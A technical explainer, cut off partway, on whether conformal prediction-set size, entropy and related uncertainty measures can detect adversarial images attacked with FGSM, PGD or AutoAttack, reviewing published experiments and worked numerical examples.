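# Prediction-set size and other uncertainty estimates as signals of adversarial images

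## Prediction sets and gradient attacks

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most are neural networks whose last layer turns raw scores (logits) into one number per class. These numbers, called softmax outputs, lie between zero and one and sum to one. Practitioners read them as probabilities, though they are not guaranteed to be accurate. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s, uses such numbers to replace the single best guess with a *prediction set*, a set of labels that contains the right one at a rate the user picks in advance. The *set size* is the number of labels in it. A clear photograph of a cat might give {cat}, while a blurred one might give {cat, dog, fox}.

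Adversarial examples are images altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. The standard attacks compute the alteration from the gradient of the model's loss, the quantity that training reduces.

Wide prediction sets have been proposed as a sign of attack, but some attacks can produce small sets. The reasoning behind the proposal is that an attacked image should leave the model unsure, and an unsure model should output many labels. Both steps have some support. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, write that sets grow when the model is uncertain or the image is hard, and call set size an indicator of the model's certainty. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the best-known gradient attack as lowering the classifier's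 confidence and raising the chance of confusion between classes. But an attack can take probability away from the correct label without spreading it over many others. If it moves nearly all of that probability to one wrong label, the model outputs a small set.

### Computing the set

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used version of the method, and it needs no retraining of the model.

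1. Train the classifier, and hold back *n* labelled images that played no part in training. These are the calibration images.
2. Choose a *nonconformity score* s(x, y), a number that grows as label y fits image x less well. Compute it for each calibration image with its true label.
3. Choose an error rate α. Sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest and take the one of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
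4. For a new image, compute the score of every possible label and put into the set each label that scores q or less.

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If the score is one minus the softmax output and q is 0.85, the prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model assigns an image probabilities of 0.60 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.10 for fox, the set is {cat, dog}.

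The argument for the rule assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the 99 calibration images and the new image together would not change their joint distribution. The true-label score of the new image is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, leaving ties aside. It passes the threshold if its rank is 90 or better, which happens with probability 90/100 whether or not the model is good.

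*Clean calibration* computes the scores on unaltered calibration images, while *attacked calibration* runs an attack on the images first. The choice changes q and therefore the prediction set for every later image.

### The choice of score

The simplest score is one minus the softmax output. Papers call this same score THR (for threshold), HPS or TPS. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, it gives the smallest sets on average but covers hard groups of images too rarely and easy ones too often.

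*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano et al., 2020) introduced adaptive prediction sets (APS) to even this out. APS scores a label by summing the softmax outputs from the most likely label down to and including that label. Many versions multiply the last term by a random number between zero and one to break ties. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos et al., 2020) introduced regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), which add a penalty of λ to the score for each place a label ranks below position k_reg.

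The choice of score matters more for building an alarm than for coverage alone, because the scores can give completely different results for the same softmax output. The table uses a ten-class model with assumed thresholds of 0.15 for the minimum probability in THR and 0.90 for the cumulative sum in APS. The APS variant is that of Angelopoulos and Bates, which also includes the label at which the sum reaches the threshold.

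| Softmax output | THR set size | APS set size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, and 0.05 shared by the rest | 2 | 3 |
| Close to 0.10 on every label | 0 | 9 |
| 0.98 on one label, right or wrong | 1 | 1 |

When a model is almost maximally unsure, THR gives an empty set and APS gives a nearly full one, so an alarm that fires only on wide sets would miss that image under THR. THR sets in this example also can't exceed six labels, because no more than six labels can each have a probability of 0.15. If the classifier is accurate enough for q to fall below 0.5, a label needs a probability above one half to enter, so every set has one label or none. An alarm that requires at least two labels would then never fire.

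APS has the opposite weakness. Image classifiers assign poorly calibrated probabilities to unlikely labels, and *Quantifying Deep Learning Model Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* (2023) warns that the resulting large sets may misrepresent the model's uncertainty. In the RAPS paper, APS sets of 101 to 1,000 labels contained the true label 97% of the time against a target of 90%, so they were larger than necessary. RAPS reduces this excess by penalizing large sets. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) found that RAPS with λ = 0.01 and k_reg = 1 produced smaller sets than APS in almost all cases. This helps users who want short lists, but set size is also the signal a detector would use, and a strong penalty could reduce the difference in size between the sets for easy and attacked images. Anyone comparing results on set size should therefore first check which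 conformal score was used.

### What the coverage guarantee covers

*Coverage* is the share of inputs whose true label is in the prediction set. For exchangeable data, split conformal prediction guarantees

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

and, if no two scores tie, the probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1). The probability is an average over the draw of the calibration images as well as the test image. Any one calibration set gives a coverage somewhat above or below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution, and for 99 images and α = 0.1 it has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. With 1,000 images coverage typically lands between 0.88 and 0.92, which is why they recommend roughly that number.

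The coverage guarantee is an average, so it can hold even when the method fails on an entire group. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example of two groups, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. If the sets always contain the true label for the large group and never for the small one, coverage is 90% and the guarantee holds. Attacked images could be the small group. Even if the calibration data contained them in exactly the right proportion, the method could fail on every one and still meet its target. Romano and colleagues point out that the stronger property, coverage of at least 1 − α for each particular image, cannot be guaranteed without strong assumptions about the data.

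The inequality also guarantees nothing about set size. Angelopoulos and Bates show this with a score that is pure random noise. The sets then contain a random sample of labels, large enough to reach the target coverage, and the guarantee holds although size carries no information about the image. Any information in the size comes from the score and the underlying model. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest grouping the test images by set size and measuring coverage within each group, which is a good check for an alarm based on set size. If a group's coverage is far below the target, the sets are too small for some of its images.

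When calibration uses clean images, the coverage guarantee does not hold for attacked images. An attacked image is computed so that its true label fits badly, so its score does not behave like another draw from the calibration scores. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) state in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* that the test image must be clean and exchangeable with the calibration data. Qian and Xing (2025) note in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* that attacking the calibration images at the same strength as the test images restores exchangeability. This restores coverage but does not flag attacked images, because a higher q lets more labels into the set of every image, including clean ones.

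### FGSM, PGD and the perturbation budget

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For an image x with true label y, a model with parameters θ and a loss L, the attacked image is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For each colour value of each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss. FGSM ignores the gradient's magnitude and moves every value by the same amount, ε, in that direction. Implementations then clip the result to the valid pixel range.

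Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes work with a linear model. If the input has d values and the weights have average magnitude m, shifting each value by ε in the worst direction moves the output by εmd. For a fixed limit on each pixel, the total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so shifting each by 8/255 moves a linear output by about 96m.

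The *perturbation budget*, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. A budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm (ℓ∞) means that each colour value, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, may move up or down by at most 8 levels, or about 0.031 on a scale from zero to one. All the values may move at once, which gives a Euclidean (ℓ2) distance of up to 1.74 for a 32-by-32 image, so a budget in one norm does not translate directly into a budget in the other. The size of change that ε represents also depends on how the inputs are scaled. In the 2014 paper, an ε of 0.007 corresponds to a single level of an 8-bit image because of how that network rescales its inputs.

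Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the budget and iterate

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where η is the step size, S is the set of permitted perturbations and Π moves any point that has left the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2. The extra steps make a difference. Their network, which they had trained on attacked images to make it resistant (*adversarial training*), classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM and 45.8% after PGD with 20 steps.

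Both attacks usually maximize the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the true label's probability. The THR score of the true label is one minus that probability, so raising the loss also raises the score, and a successful attack tends to drive the true label out of the set. Set size also depends on how the lost probability is distributed among the wrong labels, which the loss does not measure. The gradient of the loss contains a term for each wrong label, weighted by that label's current probability, so the attack generally pushes hardest towards the most probable wrong label. Over many steps, this should favour one confident wrong answer over probability spread across many labels, though a single large FGSM step may produce either.

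When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM, they already saw confident errors from its single step. On MNIST (handwritten digits) with ε = 0.25, a simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the attacked images wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3% in its wrong answers. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 the error rate was 87.15%, and the wrong labels received an average probability of 96.6%. These networks are old, the attack budgets are on other input scales (0.25 is about eight times 8/255), and nobody computed prediction sets for them. Still, an image with 97% on a wrong label gets a one-label set under the thresholds in the table above, so set size would not flag the attack.

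### AutoAttack

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020) attribute such failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. When a model gives the true label a probability very close to one, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and no longer indicates how to change the image.

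Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. On 49 models with deterministic outputs, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points in 13. For one CIFAR-10 model with vanishing gradients, the cross-entropy version of PGD left accuracy at 79.67%, while the full ensemble reduced it to 40.22%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench was using AutoAttack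 to rank more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

An evaluation of uncertainty should check how the four attacks differ before pooling them. FAB returns images on or very near the decision boundary, where the two leading labels have almost equal probability, so an uncertainty measure may well flag them. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed and can move the image far past the boundary. Failed attacks also distort the result. If the model still classifies an image correctly and confidently, the prediction set will be small, and the image will count as a miss if the evaluator labels it "attacked".

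### What the attacker knows and wants

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A *black-box* attacker has neither, and either queries the model and observes its outputs, as Square Attack does, or attacks a substitute model and hopes that the result transfers. Mądry and colleagues found that seven-step PGD reduced their CIFAR-10 network to 50.0% accuracy when it used the network's own gradients. Images computed on a separately trained copy reduced accuracy only to 64.2%, and images computed on a copy trained only on clean data left it at 86.0%, barely below its accuracy without an attack.

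An attacker can have white-box access to the classifier and still run ordinary PGD, unaware that a detector is checking the size of the prediction set. Many evaluations labeled "white-box" assume this kind of attacker.

Attacks also differ in their goals. An *untargeted* attack raises the loss on the true label to produce any wrong label. A *targeted* attack lowers the loss on a chosen label t. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the FGSM version as x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)). Lowering the loss on t raises its probability, so a targeted attack that fully succeeds produces a confident prediction and therefore a small set. An attack on a conformal classifier can also aim to exclude the true label from the set, which is how Zargarbashi and colleagues define success. Changing the top label is not enough to do this, because the set may still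 include the true label as the second most likely.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Most plots of mean set size or mean entropy show whether uncertainty rises on average under attack. An average rise is the weakest of the possible findings.

Mean set size can rise under attack even when set size is a poor way to tell attacked images from clean ones. Suppose 80% of clean images have sets of one label and 20% have sets of six, while for attacked images the shares are 70% and 30%. Mean set size then rises from 2.0 to 2.5, but flagging every image with a set of six would catch only 30% of the attacked images and would also flag 20% of the clean ones. The probability that a random attacked image has a larger set than a random clean one, counting ties as half, is 0.55, where chance is 0.5.

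Adversarial images might be harder to detect when the attacker also targets the uncertainty estimate. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack try to change the label, and none of them contains a term for prediction-set size. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the detector, can add one. In *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reverse the PGD objective, using small perturbations to raise a model's confidence in the true label. They do this to defeat tests of whether an image was in the training data, but an attacker could apply the same kind of optimisation to a wrong label to produce a small prediction set around it.

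## What an attack does to the prediction set

FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack change the prediction set even though they are not designed to target it. The set can grow, shrink or become empty, depending on how far the attack moves the probabilities and where calibration has set the threshold.

### A three-class example

In this example, a clean image has logits (3, 1, 0), and its true label is the first. Each unit of attack lowers the first logit by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, while the third stays the same. The table gives the softmax outputs and the number of labels in the prediction set, for THR with three minimum probabilities and for APS with a cumulative threshold of 0.90.

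| Units of attack | Softmax outputs | THR, minimum 0.5 | THR, minimum 0.2 | THR, minimum 0.002 | APS, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.690, 0.254, 0.057 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.468, 0.468, 0.063 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.114, 0.844, 0.042 | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.0025, 0.991, 0.007 | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) | 3 | 1 (wrong) |

With a threshold of 0.2, the set grows from one label to two and then shrinks back to one as the attack gets stronger. It holds only the right label below about 0.7 units, both leading labels between about 0.7 and 3.3 units, and only the wrong label above that range. A stronger attack therefore does not always produce a larger set, and the largest sets here come from the weaker attacks.

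At 4 units the probabilities are the same as on the clean image, with the first two labels swapped. Set size doesn't depend on which label has which probability, so the two images have sets of the same size at any threshold. At 8 units the model gives the wrong label a higher probability than it gave the right one on the clean image, and the APS set is smaller than the clean image's.

The units in the table measure how far the logits move, not ε. In a linear model the two would be proportional. In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, and FGSM computes it only once, at the clean image, so its single step may move the logits less than the budget allows. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step and usually moves them further within the same budget. If FGSM ends at 2 units and PGD at 8, then with a minimum of 0.2, FGSM produces a set of two labels and PGD produces a set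 with one wrong label.

PGD's objective also does not stop the attack in the wide region, because the cross-entropy loss keeps rising, from 0.17 on the clean image to 0.76 at 2 units, 2.2 at 4 and 6.0 at 8. The attack pushes increasingly toward the second label rather than the third, because the gradient weights each wrong label by its probability. The second label's weight is 2.7 times the third's on the clean image, 20 times at 4 units and 148 times at 8.

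Both attacks can end somewhere other than where the example puts them. A large FGSM step can jump over the wide region, as suggested by the confident errors that Goodfellow and colleagues reported. PGD can end inside that region if the perturbation budget is small or the model is robust to the attack.

### Calibrating on attacked images

The threshold has been fixed so far, but it changes if the calibration images are also attacked. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, the minimum probability THR requires for a label to enter the prediction set is the tenth-lowest true-label probability among those images. That might be 0.2 if the images are clean, but 0.002 if all 99 are strongly attacked before the scores are computed.

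All three labels then enter the set at every attack strength, including zero. Coverage is perfect in the example, but the set size is always three, so it can't distinguish attacked images from clean ones. With a real model, set sizes could still differ. If the model gives every wrong label less than 0.002 on a clean image, that image keeps a one-label set even under the lower threshold. Whether set size still helps detect attacks depends on how confident the model is on clean images and how far the attack has lowered the threshold.

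In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers that had no adversarial training, using PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 8/255. They computed APS and RAPS sets with a target coverage of 90%. On attacked images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), the average set held nearly all of the classes. On normal images, the same models gave average set sizes of 1.03 for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for CIFAR-100.

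The jump from 1.03 labels to nearly ten is weaker evidence of a good alarm than it looks, because Liu and colleagues attacked the calibration images with the same attack as the test images. They report this in their experimental settings, and their conclusion lists it as a limitation because it assumes that the defender knows the attack. The coverage figures also indicate that the calibration images were attacked, since a threshold set on clean images could hardly have kept coverage good once the attack had completely broken the classifiers.

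Such a protocol should produce near-full sets on a broken classifier. If the model's scores carried no information about the true label, a set would need to include nine labels out of ten to reach 90% coverage. The large sets therefore show that the attack destroyed the model's information about the label, but not that a deployed system would output large sets when attacked, unless that system also used the attacked threshold.

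The comparison with 1.03 and 2.39 has a related problem. The protocol treats calibration and test images alike, so these averages presumably come from clean calibration. If so, the two numbers in each pair come from different thresholds, whereas a deployed alarm has to apply one threshold, fixed in advance, to both clean and attacked images. The comparison therefore also needs the average set size of clean images under the threshold calibrated on attacked images.

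### Adversarially trained models

Adversarial training makes the attack less effective, so calibrating on attacked images no longer produces sets that include almost every class. Liu and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, that had been adversarially pre-trained at 4/255, and trained it for 60 epochs on ten-step PGD images at 8/255. For each dataset, they used one fifth of the original test images for calibration and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over three training runs with five random splits each. The table gives the average APS set size for standard adversarial training, with coverage in brackets.

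| Dataset (classes) | Clean images | AutoAttack | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 1.62 (97.42%) | 2.54 (93.25%) | 3.10 (90.55%) |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 6.19 (93.32%) | 14.29 (91.99%) | 23.79 (90.45%) |
| Caltech-256, everyday objects (257) | 13.89 (95.64%) | 23.73 (94.35%) | 43.20 (91.35%) |
| CUB-200, bird species (200) | 8.45 (92.87%) | 17.75 (91.87%) | 37.37 (90.33%) |

On all four datasets, the average prediction set for attacked images is 1.6 to 4.4 times as large as for clean images. This is more encouraging for detecting attacks than the result for undefended models, because an attack that cannot push an image far past the decision boundary tends to leave it where several labels are plausible. But the threshold is again calibrated separately for each attack, which accounts for part of the increase.

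AutoAttack is a stronger attack than PGD but gives smaller prediction sets. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy to 47.75%, compared with 50.17% for PGD. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger attack can lead to smaller sets. The way AutoAttack returns its images probably also contributes. Its standard code changes an image only if the model first classified it correctly and one of the four attacks then caused a misclassification. With a clean accuracy of 89.76%, about 42% of the CIFAR-10 images would be changed and the other 58% returned unaltered, which would pull the average set size towards the average for clean images.

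Most of the coverage figures lie above the 90% target. This may be because many versions of APS multiply the top label's whole score by a random number. A top label with a probability of 0.99 then scores above a threshold of 0.90 about 9% of the time, which leaves the set empty. Some implementations put the top label back in such cases, which raises coverage above the target. The effect is largest where the model is most confident, which would fit the table, where the excess is largest on clean images and smallest under PGD.

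Other forms of adversarial training change the set sizes but not the overall pattern. TRADES penalizes differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images, and MART gives more weight to images that the model misclassifies. Under PGD, TRADES gave larger sets than standard adversarial training on all four datasets, including 52.18 labels against 37.37 on CUB-200. Under AutoAttack, TRADES gave smaller sets than standard adversarial training on three of the four datasets, while MART gave larger sets on all four. A model can become more accurate under attack and still output larger sets. Liu and colleagues connect this to entropy, which was higher on attacked images for both TRADES and MART.

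Their own method is designed to produce smaller prediction sets. One version adds an entropy penalty to the training loss. Another gives more weight to images whose true label ranks near the top but not first, since training might still move those labels up. On CIFAR-100, the second version reduced the average set size under AutoAttack from 14.29 to 11.61, and the clean average from 6.19 to 5.21. The gap between attacked and clean images narrowed from 8.1 labels to 6.4, although the ratio hardly changed. Smaller sets are better for a person who has to read them, but they also leave a smaller difference between attacked and clean images for an alarm to detect.

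Liu and colleagues also varied the attack budget on Caltech-256. With standard adversarial training, the average prediction set under PGD attack had 21.91 labels at 4/255, 43.20 at 8/255, 78.80 at 12/255 and 136.86 at 16/255. Each budget had its own threshold, which kept coverage between 89.7% and 92.7%. The increase therefore shows how many more labels the method needs to keep its coverage against a stronger known attack, but not how large the sets would be under the fixed threshold an alarm would use.

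### Calibrating on clean images

A system that does not know which attack to expect would normally calibrate on clean images. Gendler, Weng and colleagues tested this case in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2022). They split the held-out images in half, calibrated on the clean first half and attacked only the second, and repeated the split 50 times. The attack was PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.125 on the two CIFAR datasets and 0.25 on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

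Liu and colleagues attack both the calibration half and the test half, and describe this as the same protocol Gendler and colleagues used. But Gendler and colleagues write that they calibrated first and attacked the test set afterwards. The collapse in coverage they found also makes sense only if they worked in that order.

| Dataset | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Coverage with THR, attacked |
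|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.94% | 26.7% | 27.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.03% | 12.19% | 29.24% |
| ImageNet | 75.69% | 19.59% | 38.02% |

The target coverage, meaning the share of images whose prediction set contains the true label, was 90%. On CIFAR-10, coverage under attack was almost the same as accuracy, so the sets contained the true label hardly more often than the single best guess was correct. The sets did somewhat better on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The true label was in the set but was not the top guess on at least 17% of the CIFAR-100 images and 18% of the ImageNet images.

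Gendler and colleagues repeated the experiment on clean test images and found average set sizes similar to those on attacked images, both for the ordinary conformal method and for the two smoothed variants they tested. This is the most relevant result so far for an alarm, because the threshold was the same for clean and attacked images. The sets lost the true label on most attacked images, but their average size barely changed.

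Similar average set sizes do not prove that the sizes have the same distribution. If every clean image had one label in its prediction set, while half of the attacked images had none and the other half had two, both averages would be 1.0, but an alarm could still separate the groups perfectly. The attack budget was also small. Liu and colleagues point out that robustness research commonly uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR, which is four times as large. In the three-class example, going further past the boundary made the sets smaller, but these experiments do not test whether the same happens at 0.5.

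Set size also depended on the type of score. In Gendler and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, THR sets had about the same average size in every class, while the average size of APS sets varied by class. An alarm based on APS set size could therefore fire more often for some classes than for others, even without an attack.

### Changing the attack and the threshold separately

Qian and Xing separated the two effects by varying the strength of the test attack while keeping the threshold fixed. They used the THR score with a target of 90% and calibrated with FGSM. After calibrating at 8/255, they tested budgets from 2/255 to 14/255, and after calibrating at 16/255, they tested budgets from 10/255 to 22/255. The table gives average set sizes for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) that was not adversarially trained.

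| Dataset (classes) | Calibration 8/255, test 2/255 | Calibration 8/255, test 8/255 | Calibration 8/255, test 14/255 | Calibration 16/255, test 14/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10) | 2.82 | 2.84 | 2.87 | 3.12 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 7.97 | 7.97 | 7.91 | 8.58 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 70.1 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 80.2 |
| TinyImageNet (200) | 170.0 | 160.2 | 152.7 | 174.6 |

For these models, the average size of the prediction set depended more on the attack used in calibration than on the attack under test. Making the test attack seven times as strong changed the average by less than a tenth of a label on CIFAR-10. It added about one label in 70 on CIFAR-100 and removed 17 labels on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Keeping the test attack at 14/255 and raising only the strength of the calibration attack added 0.7 labels on CIFAR-10, 9 on CIFAR-100 and 22 on TinyImageNet.

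As the test attack's budget rose from 2/255 to 14/255, coverage fell from 93.0% to 85.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.5% to 84.1% on TinyImageNet. A user who watched only the average set size would have seen no warning on CIFAR-10, and on TinyImageNet would have seen the sets shrink as coverage fell.

Qian and Xing explain the change in coverage with a first-order approximation. The test attack lowers the true label's probability by roughly its budget times the size of the gradient. The calibration attack similarly lowers the threshold, the minimum probability a label needs to enter the set. Coverage falls below the target if the test attack is stronger than the calibration attack and rises above it if weaker. The size of the change depends on how many images have a true-label probability close to the threshold. On CIFAR-10, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% for test budgets from 4/255 to 10/255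 when calibration used 8/255. When calibration used 16/255, coverage stayed in that range for test budgets from 13/255 to 18/255.

Their analysis of set size needs a stronger assumption, namely that the probability not given to the true label is divided among the wrong labels with no favourite. If there are K classes, the minimum probability is t and the wrong labels share a total of r, then the expected number of wrong labels in the set is

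$$(K-1)\left(1-\frac{t}{r}\right)^{K-2}, \qquad r>t.$$

With ten classes and t = 0.2, this gives 0.15 wrong labels when the true label still has half the probability, and 1.5 when it has none. Under this assumption, the number of wrong labels rises steadily as the attack lowers the true label's probability. In the three-class example, nearly all of the lost probability goes to one label, so the number of wrong labels never exceeds one under the same threshold. How well set size works as an alarm therefore depends heavily on how the attack divides the lost probability. A cross-entropy attack divides it unevenly, for the reasons given above.

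Adversarial training made the transformer's prediction sets much smaller on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With calibration and test attacks both at 8/255, the average CIFAR-10 set fell from 7.97 labels to 4.38 after training at 4/255 and to 2.71 after training at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, the average fell from 70.5 to 17.1 and 4.9, respectively. On TinyImageNet, training at 4/255 reduced the average from 160 to 137 labels, but training at 8/255 raised it to 178.

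Training also changed how set size varied with the test attack. For the CIFAR-10 model trained at 8/255, the sets were smallest when the test budget matched the training budget, averaging 2.71 labels at 8/255 compared with 3.01 at 2/255 and 2.98 at 14/255. For the model trained at 16/255, the average set size fell from 1.85 labels to 1.33 as the test attack grew stronger, while coverage rose from 67% to 94%. This is the reverse of what the first-order argument predicts.

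The reversal may occur because these models were both trained and tested on FGSM images. A model trained on single-step attacks can learn to recognize the pattern that FGSM adds, and then does better on strong FGSM images than on weak ones. PGD images might not show the same effect, so these models' small prediction sets are weak evidence about attacks in general.

None of these experiments plots set size against ε under a single threshold calibrated on clean images. Gendler and colleagues used a clean threshold but tested only one ε per dataset. Liu and colleagues tested four values but changed the threshold with each. Qian and Xing kept the threshold fixed over many values but always calibrated it on attacked images, and their weakest test attack was 2/255, so the comparison excludes unaltered images. With little beyond what they already had, these groups could calibrate the threshold on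 clean images, raise ε from zero in small steps with both FGSM and PGD, and count the sets of each size, including empty ones.

Some limits on how an attack changes the prediction set can be calculated without choosing a particular attack. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) bounds the coverage of ordinary prediction sets under any attack within a given budget. For each label, the method uses the lowest and highest scores that a permitted change to the image could produce. Labels that pass the threshold even at their highest score form a restrictive set, and those that pass at their lowest score form a conservative set. The prediction set for any attacked version of the image contains the restrictive set and lies within the conservative set, so its size is between theirs.

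In the three-class example, with a minimum probability of 0.2 and attacks of up to 8 units, no label passes the minimum under every attack, and two labels each pass under at least one, so the bounds on the set's size are zero and two. Only sizes one and two can occur, because the largest of three probabilities is always at least one third, which is above the minimum. The size an attack produces within such bounds depends on its objective, and *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack designed to maximize it.

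### Empty sets

A set can also lose all its labels. Under THR this happens when even the most likely label falls below the minimum probability. In the example with a minimum of 0.5, the set is empty only in a narrow range around 2 units, from about 1.87 to 2.13. This range widens as the minimum rises, and the minimum tends to be high when the classifier's clean accuracy exceeds the target coverage.

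Results from Gendler and colleagues suggest that attacks can produce many empty sets. In their CIFAR-10 test of VGG-19, an older convolutional network, accuracy was 93.1% on clean images and 54.96% under attack. Coverage with THR fell from the target of 90% to about 30%. When the model classifies an image correctly, the true label has the highest probability, so a set that lacks it must be empty. If the accuracy and coverage under attack were measured on the same images, at least about 25% of those images had empty sets. On clean images the share can't have been much above 10%, because coverage was 90% and an empty set never covers the true label.

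An alarm that fired on empty sets as well as wide ones would catch at least a quarter of the attacked images and add false alarms on at most about a tenth of clean images. The result is modest, but it comes from empty sets, whereas the usual argument about uncertainty suggests looking for wide ones.

Qian and Xing's MNIST results allow a similar calculation. The transformer trained and calibrated at 8/255 averaged 0.872 labels per set at a test budget of 14/255, with coverage of 86.4%. Every non-empty set has at least one label, so at least 12.8% of the sets were empty. A set that contains the true label can't be empty, so at most 13.6% were. Nearly all of the images that lost their true label therefore had an empty set, which an alarm can detect, rather than a set of wrong labels.

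But even under a much weaker attack of 2/255, the average set size was 0.921 labels and coverage was 91.9%, which suggests that about 8% of sets were already empty. The rise from 8% to 13% would do little to separate strongly attacked images from weakly attacked ones. The rows for the MNIST model trained at 4/255 are uninformative because they give zero for both coverage and size at every budget, which looks like a failed run rather than a model that always outputs empty sets.

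Empty sets have a different meaning under randomized APS, which drops the top label only if its probability times the random number exceeds the threshold. The probability must therefore itself be above the threshold, so empty sets occur only on images where the model is very confident, including attacked images with a confident wrong label. Treating them as a sign of doubt would be a mistake. Software that always keeps the top label never produces them. Before counting a size of zero as a flag, a builder has to check both the score and the code that turns scores into sets.

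## Other measures of uncertainty under attack

Set size is a whole number and depends on a calibrated threshold. Other measures give each image a continuous score without calibration, although an alarm still needs a cut-off. Maximum softmax probability and entropy use the same output as the prediction set, so they tend to miss the same confident errors. Mutual information compares the outputs of several models. Evidential and random-set networks output an uncertainty estimate directly, but they need special training.

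### Confidence and entropy

The *maximum softmax probability* is the probability of the top label, and a low value signals doubt. It costs nothing extra, because the system computes it anyway to classify the image. *Entropy* takes every label into account:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k.$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one label has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of log K when all K labels are equally likely. For ten labels, the maximum is 2.30 nats.

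In the three-class example above, the clean image has an entropy of 0.52 nats. The entropy rises to 0.89 at 2 units of attack, returns to 0.52 at 4 units and falls to 0.06 at 8. An alarm based on entropy or maximum softmax probability could detect the attack at 2 units. But both measures, like set size, don't depend on which label has which probability, so at 4 units they have the same values as for the clean image, and at 8 units they indicate less uncertainty than for the clean image.

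With two classes, a higher maximum probability always means a lower entropy, so the two measures rank images in the same order and detect adversarial images equally well. With more classes, the rankings can differ. For example, the outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 nats.

### Disagreement between sampled models

A single softmax output does not show why a model is unsure. A digit drawn halfway between a 1 and a 7 has no clear answer, however much training data the model has seen. Researchers call this *aleatoric* uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of training data resembling the image. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, separate the two by running an image through several versions of a model. If version t outputs the probabilities p_t, and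 p̄ is the average over all T versions, the *mutual information* is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t).$$

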